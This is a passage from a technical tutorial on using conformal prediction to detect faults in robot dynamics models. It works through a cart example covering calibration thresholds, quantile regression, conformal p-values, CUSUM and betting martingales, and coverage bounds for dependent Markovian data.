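Intervals based on the absolute error detect slightly more bearing faults on rough floor, but nearly all of their false alarms also occur there. Averaged over both floors, the faulty cart's next state falls outside the interval on about 25% of steps with the absolute error and 33% with the scaled error.

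Marques and Berenson measured a much larger effect in simulation. Their robot moved through corridors where some of the floor was slippery, and its dynamics model was correct only for normal floor. They requested 90% coverage and tested transitions from a regular grid of positions, speeds and accelerations. With a single threshold, coverage was 100% on normal floor but only 62–72% on slippery floor. On normal floor, the prediction regions had 40 to 53 times the volume of the smallest region of the same shape that achieves 90% coverage.

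The robot's state has four dimensions, two of position and two of velocity, so a region with 50 times the volume is about 2.7 times too wide in every direction. If errors are Gaussian and a fault doubled their spread in every direction, the next state would fall outside the ideal region on about 75% of steps, but outside the oversized one on only about 1%.

To fix this, Marques and Berenson sort transitions into groups by speed, action and camera image, and calibrate each group separately. Coverage was then between 90.5% and 93.8% on both kinds of floor, and the typical region was at most 15% larger than the ideal. But each group needs enough calibration data. If the cart has only three held-out crossings of a patch of tile, no finite threshold can guarantee more than 75% coverage there.

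A scaled error depends on a good estimate of the spread. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that designers usually fit this estimate to the model's training errors, which training has made artificially small. If a network has almost no training error, those errors are a poor guide to where it will be uncertain. The threshold then has to be large to compensate, and the interval's width adapts poorly to the situation. If the spread is the same everywhere, estimating it at each input only adds noise.

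#### Several features at once

Eight separate 95% intervals can fall well short of 95% joint coverage, as the previous section showed. Calibrating a single threshold on the largest of the eight scaled errors avoids this, and the designer doesn't need to know how the errors depend on each other. If the errors are Gaussian, calibration will put the threshold near 2.73 standard deviations when they are independent and near 1.96 when they always rise and fall together.

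A box still accepts odd combinations of errors, such as a long advance with a low speed reading. Suppose the cart's position and speed errors are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and the cart advances 1.5 standard deviations too far while its speed reading is 1.5 standard deviations too low. The largest scaled error is 1.5, well inside the box, but the ellipsoidal distance is 6.7, far above its 95% threshold of 2.45. If both readings were 1.5 standard deviations too high, the distance would be about 1.5, because position and speed are usually too high together.

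The drawback is that the model has to supply Σ, which has 406 separate entries for the 28 features of the simulated Ant robot in Danesh and Fern's benchmark. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, learn a Σ that changes with the state and control, and combine it with a reweighted form of conformal prediction for data outside the training distribution.

### Correcting a quantile network

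Romano and colleagues' method, *conformalized quantile regression*, starts from the two ends of a learned interval, q_lo and q_hi, and uses a signed score:

E = max(q_lo − y, y − q_hi)

The score E is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, made negative if the outcome is inside. The designer computes E for every calibration transition, takes the score at rank k as before, and moves both ends of the interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if the score is negative.

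Suppose the cart's network has learned intervals that are too narrow, ±1.5 cm on smooth floor and ±3 cm on rough. For a step from 240 cm on smooth floor, the interval runs from 248.5 to 251.5 cm. An arrival at 252.3 cm scores 0.8, and one at 251.2 cm scores −0.3. With many calibration steps, half on each floor, the score at rank k is about 0.65 cm, and the interval becomes 247.85 to 252.15 cm.

The correction is the same number of centimetres everywhere, although the network's error was twice as large on rough floor. The miss rate is now about 3% on smooth floor and 7% on rough floor, which averages to the requested 5%. A large negative correction can push the lower end of a narrow interval past the upper end. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026), which studies dependent scores, treats such an interval as empty, so an alarm would count every next state in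 that situation as a miss.

Romano and colleagues compared methods on eleven standard regression datasets, including medical spending and bicycle hire, aiming for 90% coverage. Over 20 random splits of each dataset, ordinary quantile networks covered 88.5% of outcomes on average, and conformalized ones covered 90.05%. The conformalized intervals were also shorter, averaging 1.40 in length instead of 1.49, even though half of the training data went to calibration. Conformal intervals from networks that predict the mean had an average length of 2.16 when calibrated with the absolute error and 1.81 with the scaled error.

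The random splits made the data exchangeable, so these results do not show how the method would perform on a moving robot. The ordinary networks fell only slightly short of their target coverage on average, but Romano and colleagues cite experiments in which quantile networks meant to cover 95% covered well under 50% with some training settings.

The paper also gives a version that corrects each end of the interval separately. With 2.5% allowed at each end, a normal cart would fall short of its interval on at most 2.5% of steps on average, which would suit a designer mainly worried about dragging brakes. Correcting the ends separately raised the average interval length for networks from 1.40 to 1.58.

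No published study appears to have conformalized RIQN. *Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series* (2025) comes close, as it describes implicit quantile networks as one way to learn quantiles. Danesh and Fern kept their alarm settings fixed instead of calibrating them on held-out runs.

To apply the method, the designer would request the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles for each feature, compute the signed scores on held-out runs, divide each score by a typical width for that feature, and calibrate the largest. If the data are exchangeable, this would correct the 84% coverage that heavy smoothing of the loss can cause. It would also give valid coverage for a network that ignored its level input and always returned the median. Before calibration, both ends of that network's interval would be the same number, so E would reduce to the absolute error. After calibration, the interval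 would have the same width for every input, so the network's main advantage would be lost.

### Conformal p-values

A miss is a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't distinguish a position just outside the interval from one far outside. The *conformal p-value* does, by comparing the new score with every calibration score:

p = (1 + A) / (n + 1)

Here A is the number of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one. If four of the 99 calibration errors are at least as large as the cart's latest error, p is 5/100 = 0.05. A smaller p means a more unusual step.

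A p-value of α or less is the same event as a miss. Since n − A calibration scores are lower than the new one,

p ≤ α ⇔ 1 + A ≤ α(n + 1) ⇔ n − A ≥ (1 − α)(n + 1) ⇔ n − A ≥ k.

The last step holds because n − A is a whole number and k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. At least k calibration scores are lower than the new score exactly when the new score exceeds the kth smallest of them, which is a miss. So for exchangeable data, the chance that p is at or below α is at most α.

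With n calibration errors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). If n is 99 and no calibration error is larger than 4 cm, new errors of 5 cm and 50 cm both give p = 0.01. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can replace the count with a smooth estimate of the score distribution, which allows smaller p-values, but they note that the guarantee then no longer holds.

In *Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) predict the motion of flexible objects such as an oscillating string. When the prediction error exceeds a conformal threshold, they switch from a neural network to a slower physics-based model. This is a sensible use of the method, but they make the easy mistake of misreading a low p-value. They describe a score above the threshold as showing changed dynamics with probability 1 − δ, where δ is their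 name for α.

Conformal prediction limits how often normal steps exceed the threshold. It does not give the probability that a step above the threshold is abnormal, which also depends on how common faults are. If the cart's bearing is worn on one step in a thousand, and 33% of those steps are misses, fewer than one miss in a hundred comes from a worn bearing, and the rest come from normal steps.

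### A poor model keeps its coverage

A poor model's large calibration errors raise the threshold, so its region can have the right coverage and still be too wide to detect faults, like the ±19.6 cm interval in the first section. The table compares models of different quality when a dragging brake makes the cart stop 4 cm short at every step. Each model has a large calibration set and Gaussian errors:

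| Spread of the model's normal errors | Threshold | Misses, no fault | Misses, brake dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1.96 cm | 5% | 98% |
| 2 cm | 3.92 cm | 5% | 52% |
| 5 cm | 9.8 cm | 5% | 13% |
| 10 cm | 19.6 cm | 5% | 7% |

When a brake drags, almost every step is a miss with the best model, but misses become only slightly more common with the worst, so an operator would need many steps to notice. All four models would get the same result in a coverage check on normal runs, so the designer has to compare the widths of their regions or test them on faults to tell them apart.

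Narrow regions do not guarantee detection either if the score measures the wrong thing. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied scores that are computed before a robot takes an action and measure how closely the predicted transition resembles the training data. In one test, a simulated vehicle steered around an obstacle. Its training runs contained no collisions, so they included only safe steering near the obstacle, and the model learned little about what other steering would do there.

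The model predicted much the same outcomes for unsafe steering as for safe steering. The average score based on distance to the nearest training examples stayed below the 90% threshold for every steering change tested. Disagreement between several models did not reliably help, because the models could share the same mistake.

Yu and colleagues also prove a general version of this failure. Suppose each unit of change in the command moves the true next state by at least m and the predicted one by at most L, where L is smaller than m. Once the change is large enough to outweigh any initial error, the prediction error grows by at least m − L per unit, while the score grows at most in proportion to L. If L is small enough, some commands have large errors but scores below the threshold.

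If the cart's model had been trained almost entirely on 10 cm commands, for example, it might also predict a 10 cm advance for a 30 cm command. That predicted transition would resemble the training data, so a score based only on the prediction would not flag it. A next-state alarm compares the prediction with the cart's actual movement, so it would measure a 20 cm error, but only after the cart had moved.

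## From misses to an alarm

Normal steps produce misses too, so one miss cannot show that the dynamics have changed. In a normal 500-step run, the cart's 95% interval produces about 25 misses. Even with a 99.9% interval, the chance of at least one miss over the same run is about 39% if the errors are independent.

For a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, the designer could divide the 5% among the 500 steps, as was done earlier for several features, so that each step may miss with probability 0.01%. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. But a conformal threshold that strict needs at least 9,999 calibration scores. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which monitors image generators, sets a separate threshold for each step from the scores of normal runs at that step. For the cart, this would take 9,999 normal runs. The paper compares this method with calibrating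 the largest score of each run, which needs far fewer runs.

### One score per episode

For each normal episode i, the designer records only the largest score:

Mᵢ = max over t of sᵢ,ₜ

The threshold is the Mᵢ at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among n episodes. In a new episode, the alarm sounds at the first step whose score exceeds the threshold. An episode therefore has an alarm if and only if its largest score exceeds the threshold, so the proof in the previous section applies with episodes in place of transitions. If the episodes are exchangeable, at most a share α of normal episodes has a false alarm, however the steps within an episode depend on each other.

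For α = 0.05, calibration needs at least 19 scores, which now means at least 19 normal episodes. With only 19, about one calibration set in seven gives a false-alarm rate above 10%.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies the method to agents that follow written directions through buildings. Its scores rate possible actions instead of next states, but the same theorem applies. Over 300 random splits of the episodes, the share of episodes with every step covered was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. Coverage was lower when the test episodes came from buildings outside the calibration set, because those episodes were not exchangeable with the calibration episodes.

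On smooth floor, the largest of 500 independent errors exceeds 3.88 cm in 5% of normal runs. If a dragging brake makes the cart stop 4 cm short, the error exceeds that threshold on more than half of the steps, and the alarm sounds almost at once. With the worn bearing, the error exceeds it on only about 5% of steps, so the alarm takes an average of 19 steps to sound.

One difficult stretch can raise the threshold for the whole run. If the second half of every run is on rough floor, the threshold rises to about 7.4 cm, which is far too high for the smooth half. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a constant threshold of this kind as simple but conservative. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, lets the threshold vary over time. It calibrates

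Rᵢ = max over t of (sᵢ,ₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ is the average normal score at step t and σₜ describes how much normal scores vary there. If q is the calibrated value of R, the threshold at step t is μₜ + qσₜ. This helps only if the difficult stretch comes at about the same step in every run.

The exact guarantee requires μₜ and σₜ to come from different episodes than q, but *Foresight* computes all three from the same episodes. It also picks the α that gives the best balanced accuracy, so α is no longer a false-alarm rate the designer set in advance. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar threshold without the small correction that turns n into n + 1, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

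### Adding up small errors

A fault may never produce one very large error. Suppose the brake drags only slightly, so that the cart stops 1 cm short on average. Each error looks normal, but too many of them are in the same direction. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds them up:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − d)

The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a limit h. The designer sets the drift d between the average score on normal steps and the average score under the fault. The total then tends to fall back to zero while the cart runs normally and to climb once the fault begins.

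Let sₜ be how far, in centimetres, the cart falls short of its predicted position, with d = 0.5 and h = 5. If errors are independent, a normal cart on smooth floor triggers a false alarm about once in 930 steps, and the alarm detects the slight drag after about 10 steps on average. A rule based on single steps with the same false-alarm rate would sound whenever the cart was at least 3.07 cm short, and would take about 52 steps on average to detect the same drag.

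The figure of 930 relies on independence. If normal errors tend to persist in one direction for several steps, the total climbs more often and causes more false alarms. This may partly explain the high false-alarm rate of Danesh and Fern's CUSUM alarm for RIQN. The designer can avoid the assumption by running CUSUM on normal episodes, recording the highest total in each, and setting h by episode calibration. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates STAC, an accumulating robot-failure score, this way.

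### Betting against normal data

A *test martingale* turns monitoring into a betting game. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new score before seeing it. The bets are fair if the data are normal, so the capital does not grow on average. A large capital is therefore evidence that the data are not normal. A *conformal test martingale* bets on conformal p-values:

Mₜ = f(p₁) · f(p₂) · … · f(pₜ)

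The betting function f is never negative, and its average over p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1.

*Ville's inequality* limits false alarms over the whole run. For normal data and any c above 1,

P(Mₜ ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the bettor stops playing on reaching c. The game is fair, so the average capital after any number of steps is still 1. If a share r of normal runs has reached c, those runs contribute at least r · c to the average, and the other runs contribute at least 0. So r · c is at most 1. An alarm that sounds at 100 therefore gives a false alarm in at most 1% of normal runs, however long they last.

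On the cart, the bettor can bet that misses occur on 32.7% of steps instead of the normal 5%. A miss then multiplies the capital by 0.327/0.05, or about 6.54, and a hit multiplies it by 0.673/0.95, or about 0.708. On normal steps, the average factor is 0.05 × 6.54 + 0.95 × 0.708 = 1, so the bet is fair.

After the bearing wears out, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of

0.327 · ln 6.54 + 0.673 · ln 0.708 ≈ 0.38

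per step. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, a new bettor reaches 100 after roughly 12 steps. The exact median is 11 steps and the mean is about 14, because the final miss usually carries the capital well past 100. An alarm that sounded at the first miss would take only 3 steps, but it would also sound once every 20 normal steps on average.

*CURA* (2026), which monitors AI agents that operate computers, replaced CUSUM with a betting martingale on the same recorded runs. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10% per run, the martingale raised false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs. It raised alarms earlier than CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

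### Where the p-values come from

Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. The p-values in the previous section do not meet this condition. They come from comparing every new score with the same calibration set, so they depend on each other, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out.

In a long run, this can cause a false alarm. With the half-width of 1.70 cm from an unlucky calibration set, 8.9% of normal steps are misses. A cautious bettor who bets on a miss rate of 10% multiplies the capital by 2 on a miss and by 0.947 on a hit. At a true miss rate of 8.9%, the capital grows on average and reaches 100 after about 370 steps, even though nothing is wrong with the cart. About 15% of calibration sets of 99 errors would eventually lead to a false alarm.

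Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that Ville's bound does not automatically hold for p-values from a fixed split. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares every new score with the same 500 scores, so it calls its false-alarm levels nominal.

Online p-values solve this problem by adding each new score to the comparison set:

pₜ = (Aₜ + θₜBₜ) / t

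Here Aₜ is the number of scores so far that are higher than the latest one, Bₜ is the number equal to it (including itself), and θₜ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform, and Ville's inequality holds exactly. The designer can begin with a calibration set and extend it as the cart runs.

However, faulty steps also join the comparison set. As they accumulate, large errors stop being unusual and the p-values drift back towards uniform. In one run in *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021), the capital stopped growing about 900 observations after a change.

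Early faults are the hardest to detect. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that no method that limits false alarms for every possible distribution can be sure of detecting every change when the change comes after a fixed number of observations. If the bearing wears out at step 10 and there is no earlier calibration data, waiting longer adds more faulty steps but no more normal ones to compare them with.

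### Choosing the bet

The bettor above knew that the fault would raise the miss rate to 33%, but a real designer does not. If a milder fault raises it only to 10%, the bet on 33% loses capital on average and may never detect the fault. The cautious bet on 10% can detect both faults but takes about 24 steps for the worn bearing. The designer can also split the starting capital equally between the two bets and add up the results. The total is always at least half of what the better bet would have reached alone, so detecting the worn bearing takes at most about two extra steps.

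*Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (Dai and Bouguelia, 2018) describes other options. The power martingale uses f(p) = εp^(ε−1), which is largest for very small p-values, and a mixture martingale averages over many values of ε. A plug-in martingale uses the estimated density of recent p-values as f, on the assumption that the next p-value will follow the same distribution.

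Vovk and colleagues use the betting function 1 + ε(p − 0.5), which bets on low p-values when ε is −1, on high ones when ε is 1, and not at all when ε is 0. A small part of the capital moves between these three options at each step. In their test, a model learned to predict the quality of white wines from chemical measurements, and the data then switched to red wines. With a neural network and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 wines when the score was the signed error and 88 when it was the absolute error. With another model, the delays were 156 and 720. The shorter delays with the signed error suggest that the errors moved mostly in one direction.

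The cart's worn bearing would reverse that result. It makes errors larger in both directions, so p-values from signed errors pile up near both 0 and 1. Their average is still 0.5, so a straight-line bet gains nothing. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds a curved bet, 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1), which can gain when p-values are near either 0 or 1. On the wine data with absolute errors, adding it reduced the median delay from 86 to 83 wines for an alarm at 100, and from 165 to 141 for an alarm at a million.

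### Capital lost before the fault

A fair bet keeps the average capital at 1, but only because rare runs with very large gains offset the many normal runs in which the capital shrinks. For the cart, the natural logarithm of the capital falls by about 0.23 per normal step. After 250 normal steps, the capital is typically around 10⁻²⁵, and if the bearing is worn from then on, the capital takes about 165 steps to reach 100. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, a million normal observations reduced the median capital to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

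Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. One remedy is to apply CUSUM to the capital:

γₜ = f(pₜ) · max(γₜ₋₁, 1)

Whenever the capital falls below 1, the bettor starts again from 1. Taking logarithms gives the earlier CUSUM rule, apart from when it resets to zero. For the cart's bet, this rule amounts to scoring each miss as 1 and each hit as 0, with a drift of 0.155 and a limit of 2.07. The drift lies between the normal miss rate of 5% and the faulty rate of 33%.

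Restarting without a penalty loses Ville's guarantee, and a false alarm will eventually occur. The average time until a false alarm is still at least c steps when the alarm threshold is c. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which adds up the gains from every possible starting point instead of taking the largest, has the same lower bound.

The mean time to a false alarm can be long even when many false alarms come early. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with c set to a million. The mean was about 1.1 million observations, but a quarter of the false alarms came within the first 320,000.

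Bhattacharyya and Ramdas avoid this trade-off by dividing the starting capital of 1 among bettors who begin at different steps. The total is still a fair bet, so Ville's inequality holds. A bettor who begins when the fault does has lost nothing on normal steps, but has only a small share of the capital. With the shares Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend, the bettor who starts after 250 normal steps has about 0.00013, and the cart's alarm sounds about 36 steps after the fault. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same idea to monitor predicted probabilities.

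In Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's simulations, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 when the change came at the latest time they tested. The method was also very conservative, with a false alarm in only 1 of 1,000 normal runs of 2,000 steps when the permitted false-alarm probability was 5%. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) tries to reduce this conservatism by calibrating the alarm level for a run of known length.

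### Delay against false alarms

The table compares these rules when the bearing wears out halfway through a 500-step run on a smooth floor. Errors are independent and Gaussian, the calibration set is large, and the bettor is given the miss rate after the fault.

| Rule | False alarms, no fault | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| First miss of the 95% interval | Once in 20 steps | 3 steps |
| Episode maximum, threshold 3.88 cm | 5% of runs | 19 steps |
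| CUSUM on misses, alarm at 100 | Once in 1,000 steps | 12 steps |
| Martingale from step 1, alarm at 100 | At most 1% of runs, of any length | 165 steps |
| Martingale with restarts, alarm at 100 | At most 1% of runs, of any length | 36 steps |

For this fault, the more elaborate rules are not clearly better. An alarm at the first error beyond 3.29 cm also gives one false alarm in 1,000 steps, and it detects the worn bearing after 10 steps on average, slightly faster than CUSUM on misses. Even if its permitted false-alarm rate were raised to 5%, the martingale with restarts would take about 31 steps, compared with 19 for the episode maximum. But the martingale needs no fixed run length, which suits a cart that runs for days.

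CUSUM and the martingale do poorly here partly because they use only hits and misses. An error of 6 cm is much stronger evidence than one of 2 cm, but both count as one miss. If the bettor used the size of each error and knew both distributions, the logarithm of the capital would grow by 0.81 per faulty step instead of 0.38.

This growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how easily data can distinguish the faulty distribution from the normal one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that turning observations into scores can never increase D. They also show that, for late changes and rare false alarms, the best possible delay is about ln γ / D, where γ is the average number of steps to a false alarm. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore delays the cart's alarm by about 3 more steps if it uses full errors, and 6 if it uses only misses.

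### Exchangeability can fail without a fault

A conformal test martingale tests whether the scores are exchangeable, and scores can stop being exchangeable while the dynamics stay the same. If the interval was set on smooth floor and the cart rolls onto rough floor, the capital grows as it would with a worn bearing. Scaling the errors prevents this false alarm, but the scores can still change for other reasons, such as a new policy.

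One score in Vovk and colleagues' wine test ignored wine quality and measured only how far a wine's chemistry was from the training examples. It gave the fastest alarm, with a median delay of 29 wines. For a robot, a score like this would detect unfamiliar states even if the dynamics in those states were unchanged. Weighted martingales such as Prinster and colleagues' WATCH are designed to allow for some changes of this kind.

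In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured how often the problem arises in practice. They used a martingale to monitor a system that, as it runs, corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. On artificial exchangeable scores, the alarm sounded in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data with no added faults, it sounded in all 135 runs, although Ville's bound would allow only about 7.

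Real data may contain real changes, so Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift. The alarm sounded in all 60 runs. The scores came from the system's own adjustments, which were enough to break exchangeability. Switching to CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors did not help on the real data, where both again sounded in all 135 runs.

The alarms also did harm, because each one made the system adapt more aggressively. During one difficult stretch of weather data, this raised the peak error to twelve times what it was without the monitor.

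Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in shuffled batches, so that the order within a batch cannot trigger an alarm. For a moving cart, shuffling would remove the effect of similarity between neighbouring steps within a batch, but not differences between batches. It would also delay the alarm until a batch was full.

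## Theory: successive states are not independent

Successive steps of a cart are correlated even if the cart never wears out and always runs under the same policy. If it is on rough floor now, it will probably still be on rough floor at the next step. The usual coverage proof assumes exchangeable scores, so it doesn't apply when a designer calibrates on one long run and then checks the next step of that run. Several theorems bound how much the correlation can reduce coverage.

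### Mixing time

In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. When the dynamics and the policy are fixed and the policy depends only on the current state, a machine's successive states form a Markov chain. The *stationary distribution* gives the long-run share of time that the chain spends in each state. If the first state is drawn from this distribution, every later state has the same distribution.

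The *mixing time*, t_mix, measures how long it takes until the chain's starting state has little effect on the distribution of its current state. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The mixing time is the smallest number of steps after which the total variation distance between the distribution of the chain's state and the stationary distribution is at most 1/4, whatever the starting state.

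Suppose the floor under the cart switches between smooth and rough with a probability of 0.7% at each step. Each stretch of smooth or rough floor then lasts 143 steps on average, and the cart spends half its time on each type. The state consists of the floor type and the prediction error. A cart that starts on smooth floor is on smooth floor t steps later with probability ½ + ½ · 0.986ᵗ. The distance from the stationary distribution is ½ · 0.986ᵗ, which first drops below 1/4 at t = 50, so the mixing time is 50 steps.

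### A bound from the mixing time

*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) considers a designer who trains a model on one stretch of data, calibrates on the next n steps and then predicts the step after that. It covers both calibration after a restart, which makes the calibration data independent of the training data, and calibration on a continuation of the training run.

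With a restart, they prove that coverage is at least 1 − α − γ, where

γ = u + exp(−(2n / 9t_mix) · (u − δ̄)²) + δₙ₊₁

Here δₙ₊₁ is the distance from the stationary distribution at the new step, and δ̄ is the average distance over the calibration steps. Any u above δ̄ is allowed, and the best choice minimizes γ. If the chain converges to its stationary distribution exponentially fast, the smallest γ is of order √(t_mix ln n / n), with or without a restart.

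For a mixing time of 50 and 10,000 calibration steps, γ is about 0.21 if constants are ignored. The full formula gives 0.31 for a cart that starts on either floor with equal probability. A nominal 95% interval then has a guaranteed coverage of only 64%, which is too low to certify a 5% miss rate. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about 19 million calibration steps.

The proof rests on how closely the calibrated threshold follows the true quantile of the scores:

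1. Take the score that a share α + u of steps exceeds in the long run. It is slightly lower than the ideal threshold, which only a share α exceeds.
2. If the chain starts in its stationary distribution, about n(α + u) calibration scores should exceed this lower value. The calibrated threshold can fall below it only if fewer than nα do, a shortfall of more than nu.
3. A concentration inequality for Markov chains limits the chance of such a shortfall to exp(−2nu² / 9t_mix).
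4. Unless that happens, coverage is at least 1 − α − u. Adding the chance of a shortfall to u gives γ.

If the steps were independent, the exponent in line 3 would be −2nu². The inequality therefore gives the same bound for 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 50 as for about 22 independent steps (10,000/450).

### Keeping one step in K

Steps further apart in a run are less correlated, so Zheng and Proutiere also propose *K-split* calibration, which keeps only one calibration step in every K. If K is well above the mixing time, the remaining steps are almost independent and the ordinary conformal proof nearly applies. For a calibration run that starts in the stationary distribution, coverage is at most 2(n/K)β(K) below the target. The *mixing coefficient* β(K) is the total variation distance between the actual run and one in which the parts before and after a gap of K steps are independent.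 For the cart, β(K) is ½ · 0.986ᴷ.

K must be large enough to reduce the correlation but small enough to leave enough steps. Zheng and Proutiere recommend a K of order t_mix ln n and derive a shortfall of order t_mix / (n ln n). Ignoring constants again, that is about 0.0005 here, roughly 400 times smaller than 0.21.

This order is somewhat optimistic because the proof approximates K inside an exponential, where a small error matters. Substituting the recommended K into the bound without approximation gives a shortfall larger by a factor of about ln n. For the cart, the shortfall is then 0.7 percentage points, still far below 31.

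The larger problem is too little data. The recommended K for the cart is 556, which leaves about 18 of the 10,000 steps. A 95% threshold needs at least 19, so the alarm would never sound. A slightly longer run would supply enough steps for that threshold, but a 99.9% interval needs 999 remaining steps, which would take about 1.2 million steps of normal driving.

Zheng and Proutiere tested ordinary calibration, K-split and a version of K-split that corrects for having few steps left. In one simulation, a random walk moved around a ring of 20 positions and stayed put half the time. In another, each value was 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. Both used 10,000 training steps and 1,000 runs per setting. All three methods approached the requested coverage as the calibration set grew, but plain K-split exceeded it when few steps remained. A thousand runs measure coverage only to within one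 or two percentage points, which is too imprecise to confirm a gap as small as 0.05 points.

Zheng and Proutiere also predicted minute-by-minute changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swedish krona in 2022, using 43,200 minutes of data each for training and calibration. All three methods reached the requested coverage, but this was an easy case because the dependence faded quickly. They estimated that it was multiplied by 0.57 each minute, whereas the cart's is multiplied by 0.986 each step. None of these tests shows that thinning was necessary.

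### Why the actual loss is usually small

For the cart with 10,000 calibration steps and the absolute error as its score, average coverage is about 0.03 percentage points below 95%. The bound of 31 points is much larger partly because it allows for a threshold that is always too low. In practice, the threshold is too low after some calibration runs and too high after others, and the effects on average coverage nearly cancel.

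Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, use a different argument. Deleting τ scores from the calibration set moves the threshold by at most τ places in the ranking, which changes coverage by roughly τ/n at most. So they cut the run in two, delete τ steps at the cut and swap the two pieces. If the pieces are almost independent, swapping them barely changes the joint distribution, so almost any calibration step could equally have been the new one. For a stationary chain and a model trained on separate data, the loss of coverage is at most

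min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)]

For the cart, the best τ is about 350 and the bound on lost coverage is 4.2 percentage points, which guarantees at least 90.8% coverage. Barber and Pananjady prove that at α = 0.05, coverage for some processes falls short by nearly a quarter of this bound. A much better guarantee for the cart would therefore need information beyond its mixing coefficients.

They illustrate the result with errors that are each the sum of the latest t + 1 random shocks. Errors more than t steps apart share no shocks, so β(t) is zero and the loss of coverage is at most t/(n + 1). With t = 50 and n = 10,000, that is half a percentage point. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier bound of order √(t/n), or about 7 points here.

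Coverage depends on correlation between the scores, not between the states. With scaled errors, the cart's scores are independent even though the floor type is strongly correlated, and coverage is at least 95%. A good dynamics model can also leave errors that are less correlated than the states, because it accounts for the predictable part of the motion.

A model with memory can reintroduce correlation, since neighbouring predictions use some of the same past observations. Barber and Pananjady's bound allows for a memory of L steps by adding roughly L/n to the loss. RIQN's recurrent memory has no fixed length, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

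Oliveira and colleagues measured how strong the dependence has to be before coverage suffers. They requested 90% coverage from a conformalized quantile model that predicted each value from the previous 11. In one simulation, each value was a fixed multiple of the last plus noise:

| Multiple | Steps for a deviation to halve | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.99 | up to 69 | above 89% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 81% |
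| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 77% |

A perfect model's errors would be independent in all these cases, so the losses in coverage must come from imperfect predictions. The slowest series can drift well outside the range seen in training, which may explain why the model failed there. In a second simulation, a hidden state switched between two values, much like the cart's floor. Coverage fell below 88% only when the state repeated with probability above 0.999, compared with 0.993 for the cart.

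Correlation has a larger effect on the reliability of a single calibration run. Across runs of 10,000 steps, the share of steps that the cart spends on rough floor has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A run with too much smooth floor gives a threshold that is too low. When the score is the absolute error, the true miss rate therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points across calibration runs, compared with 0.2 for independent steps. About 1,200 independent steps would give the same spread as these 10,000 correlated ones.

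### Runs that never settle

These results are of little use for short episodes. A LunarLander flight goes through descent and landing once and then ends, so its states never settle into a stationary distribution. If the cart always starts on smooth floor and calibration uses a single run of 100 steps, Zheng and Proutiere's γ is above 1, which gives no guarantee.

Oliveira and colleagues sketch an extension to data whose distribution changes over time. It lowers the guaranteed coverage by a further penalty, the total variation distance between the distributions of the new step and a randomly chosen calibration step. This works for slow drift. But if all the calibration steps are on smooth floor and the new step is on rough floor, the penalty is 1 and the bound again guarantees no coverage. Episode-level calibration avoids this problem by treating whole runs as the exchangeable units.

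### Average coverage can hide clusters

None of these theorems guarantees that misses will be evenly spread. With the absolute error as the score, coverage over a long run is 95%, but an average stretch of rough floor contains 14 misses and most smooth stretches contain none.

Calibrating each situation separately helps if there are enough data. Oliveira and colleagues did this for minute-by-minute changes in the euro–dollar rate, again with a 90% coverage target. With 500 calibration points in total, coverage was 87.6% in volatile periods and 90.1% in calm ones. With 5,000, it was 89.9% and 90.1%.

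Faults can also come in bursts. Suppose a loose bearing doubles the spread of the cart's errors for 10 steps in every 1,000, and the designer uses scaled errors. Misses are more than six times as common during a burst, but the overall miss rate rises only from 5% to 5.3%, so someone checking average coverage would probably overlook the fault. If the same bursts occurred in the calibration run, the coverage theorems could still hold, but the alarm would treat the bursts as normal.

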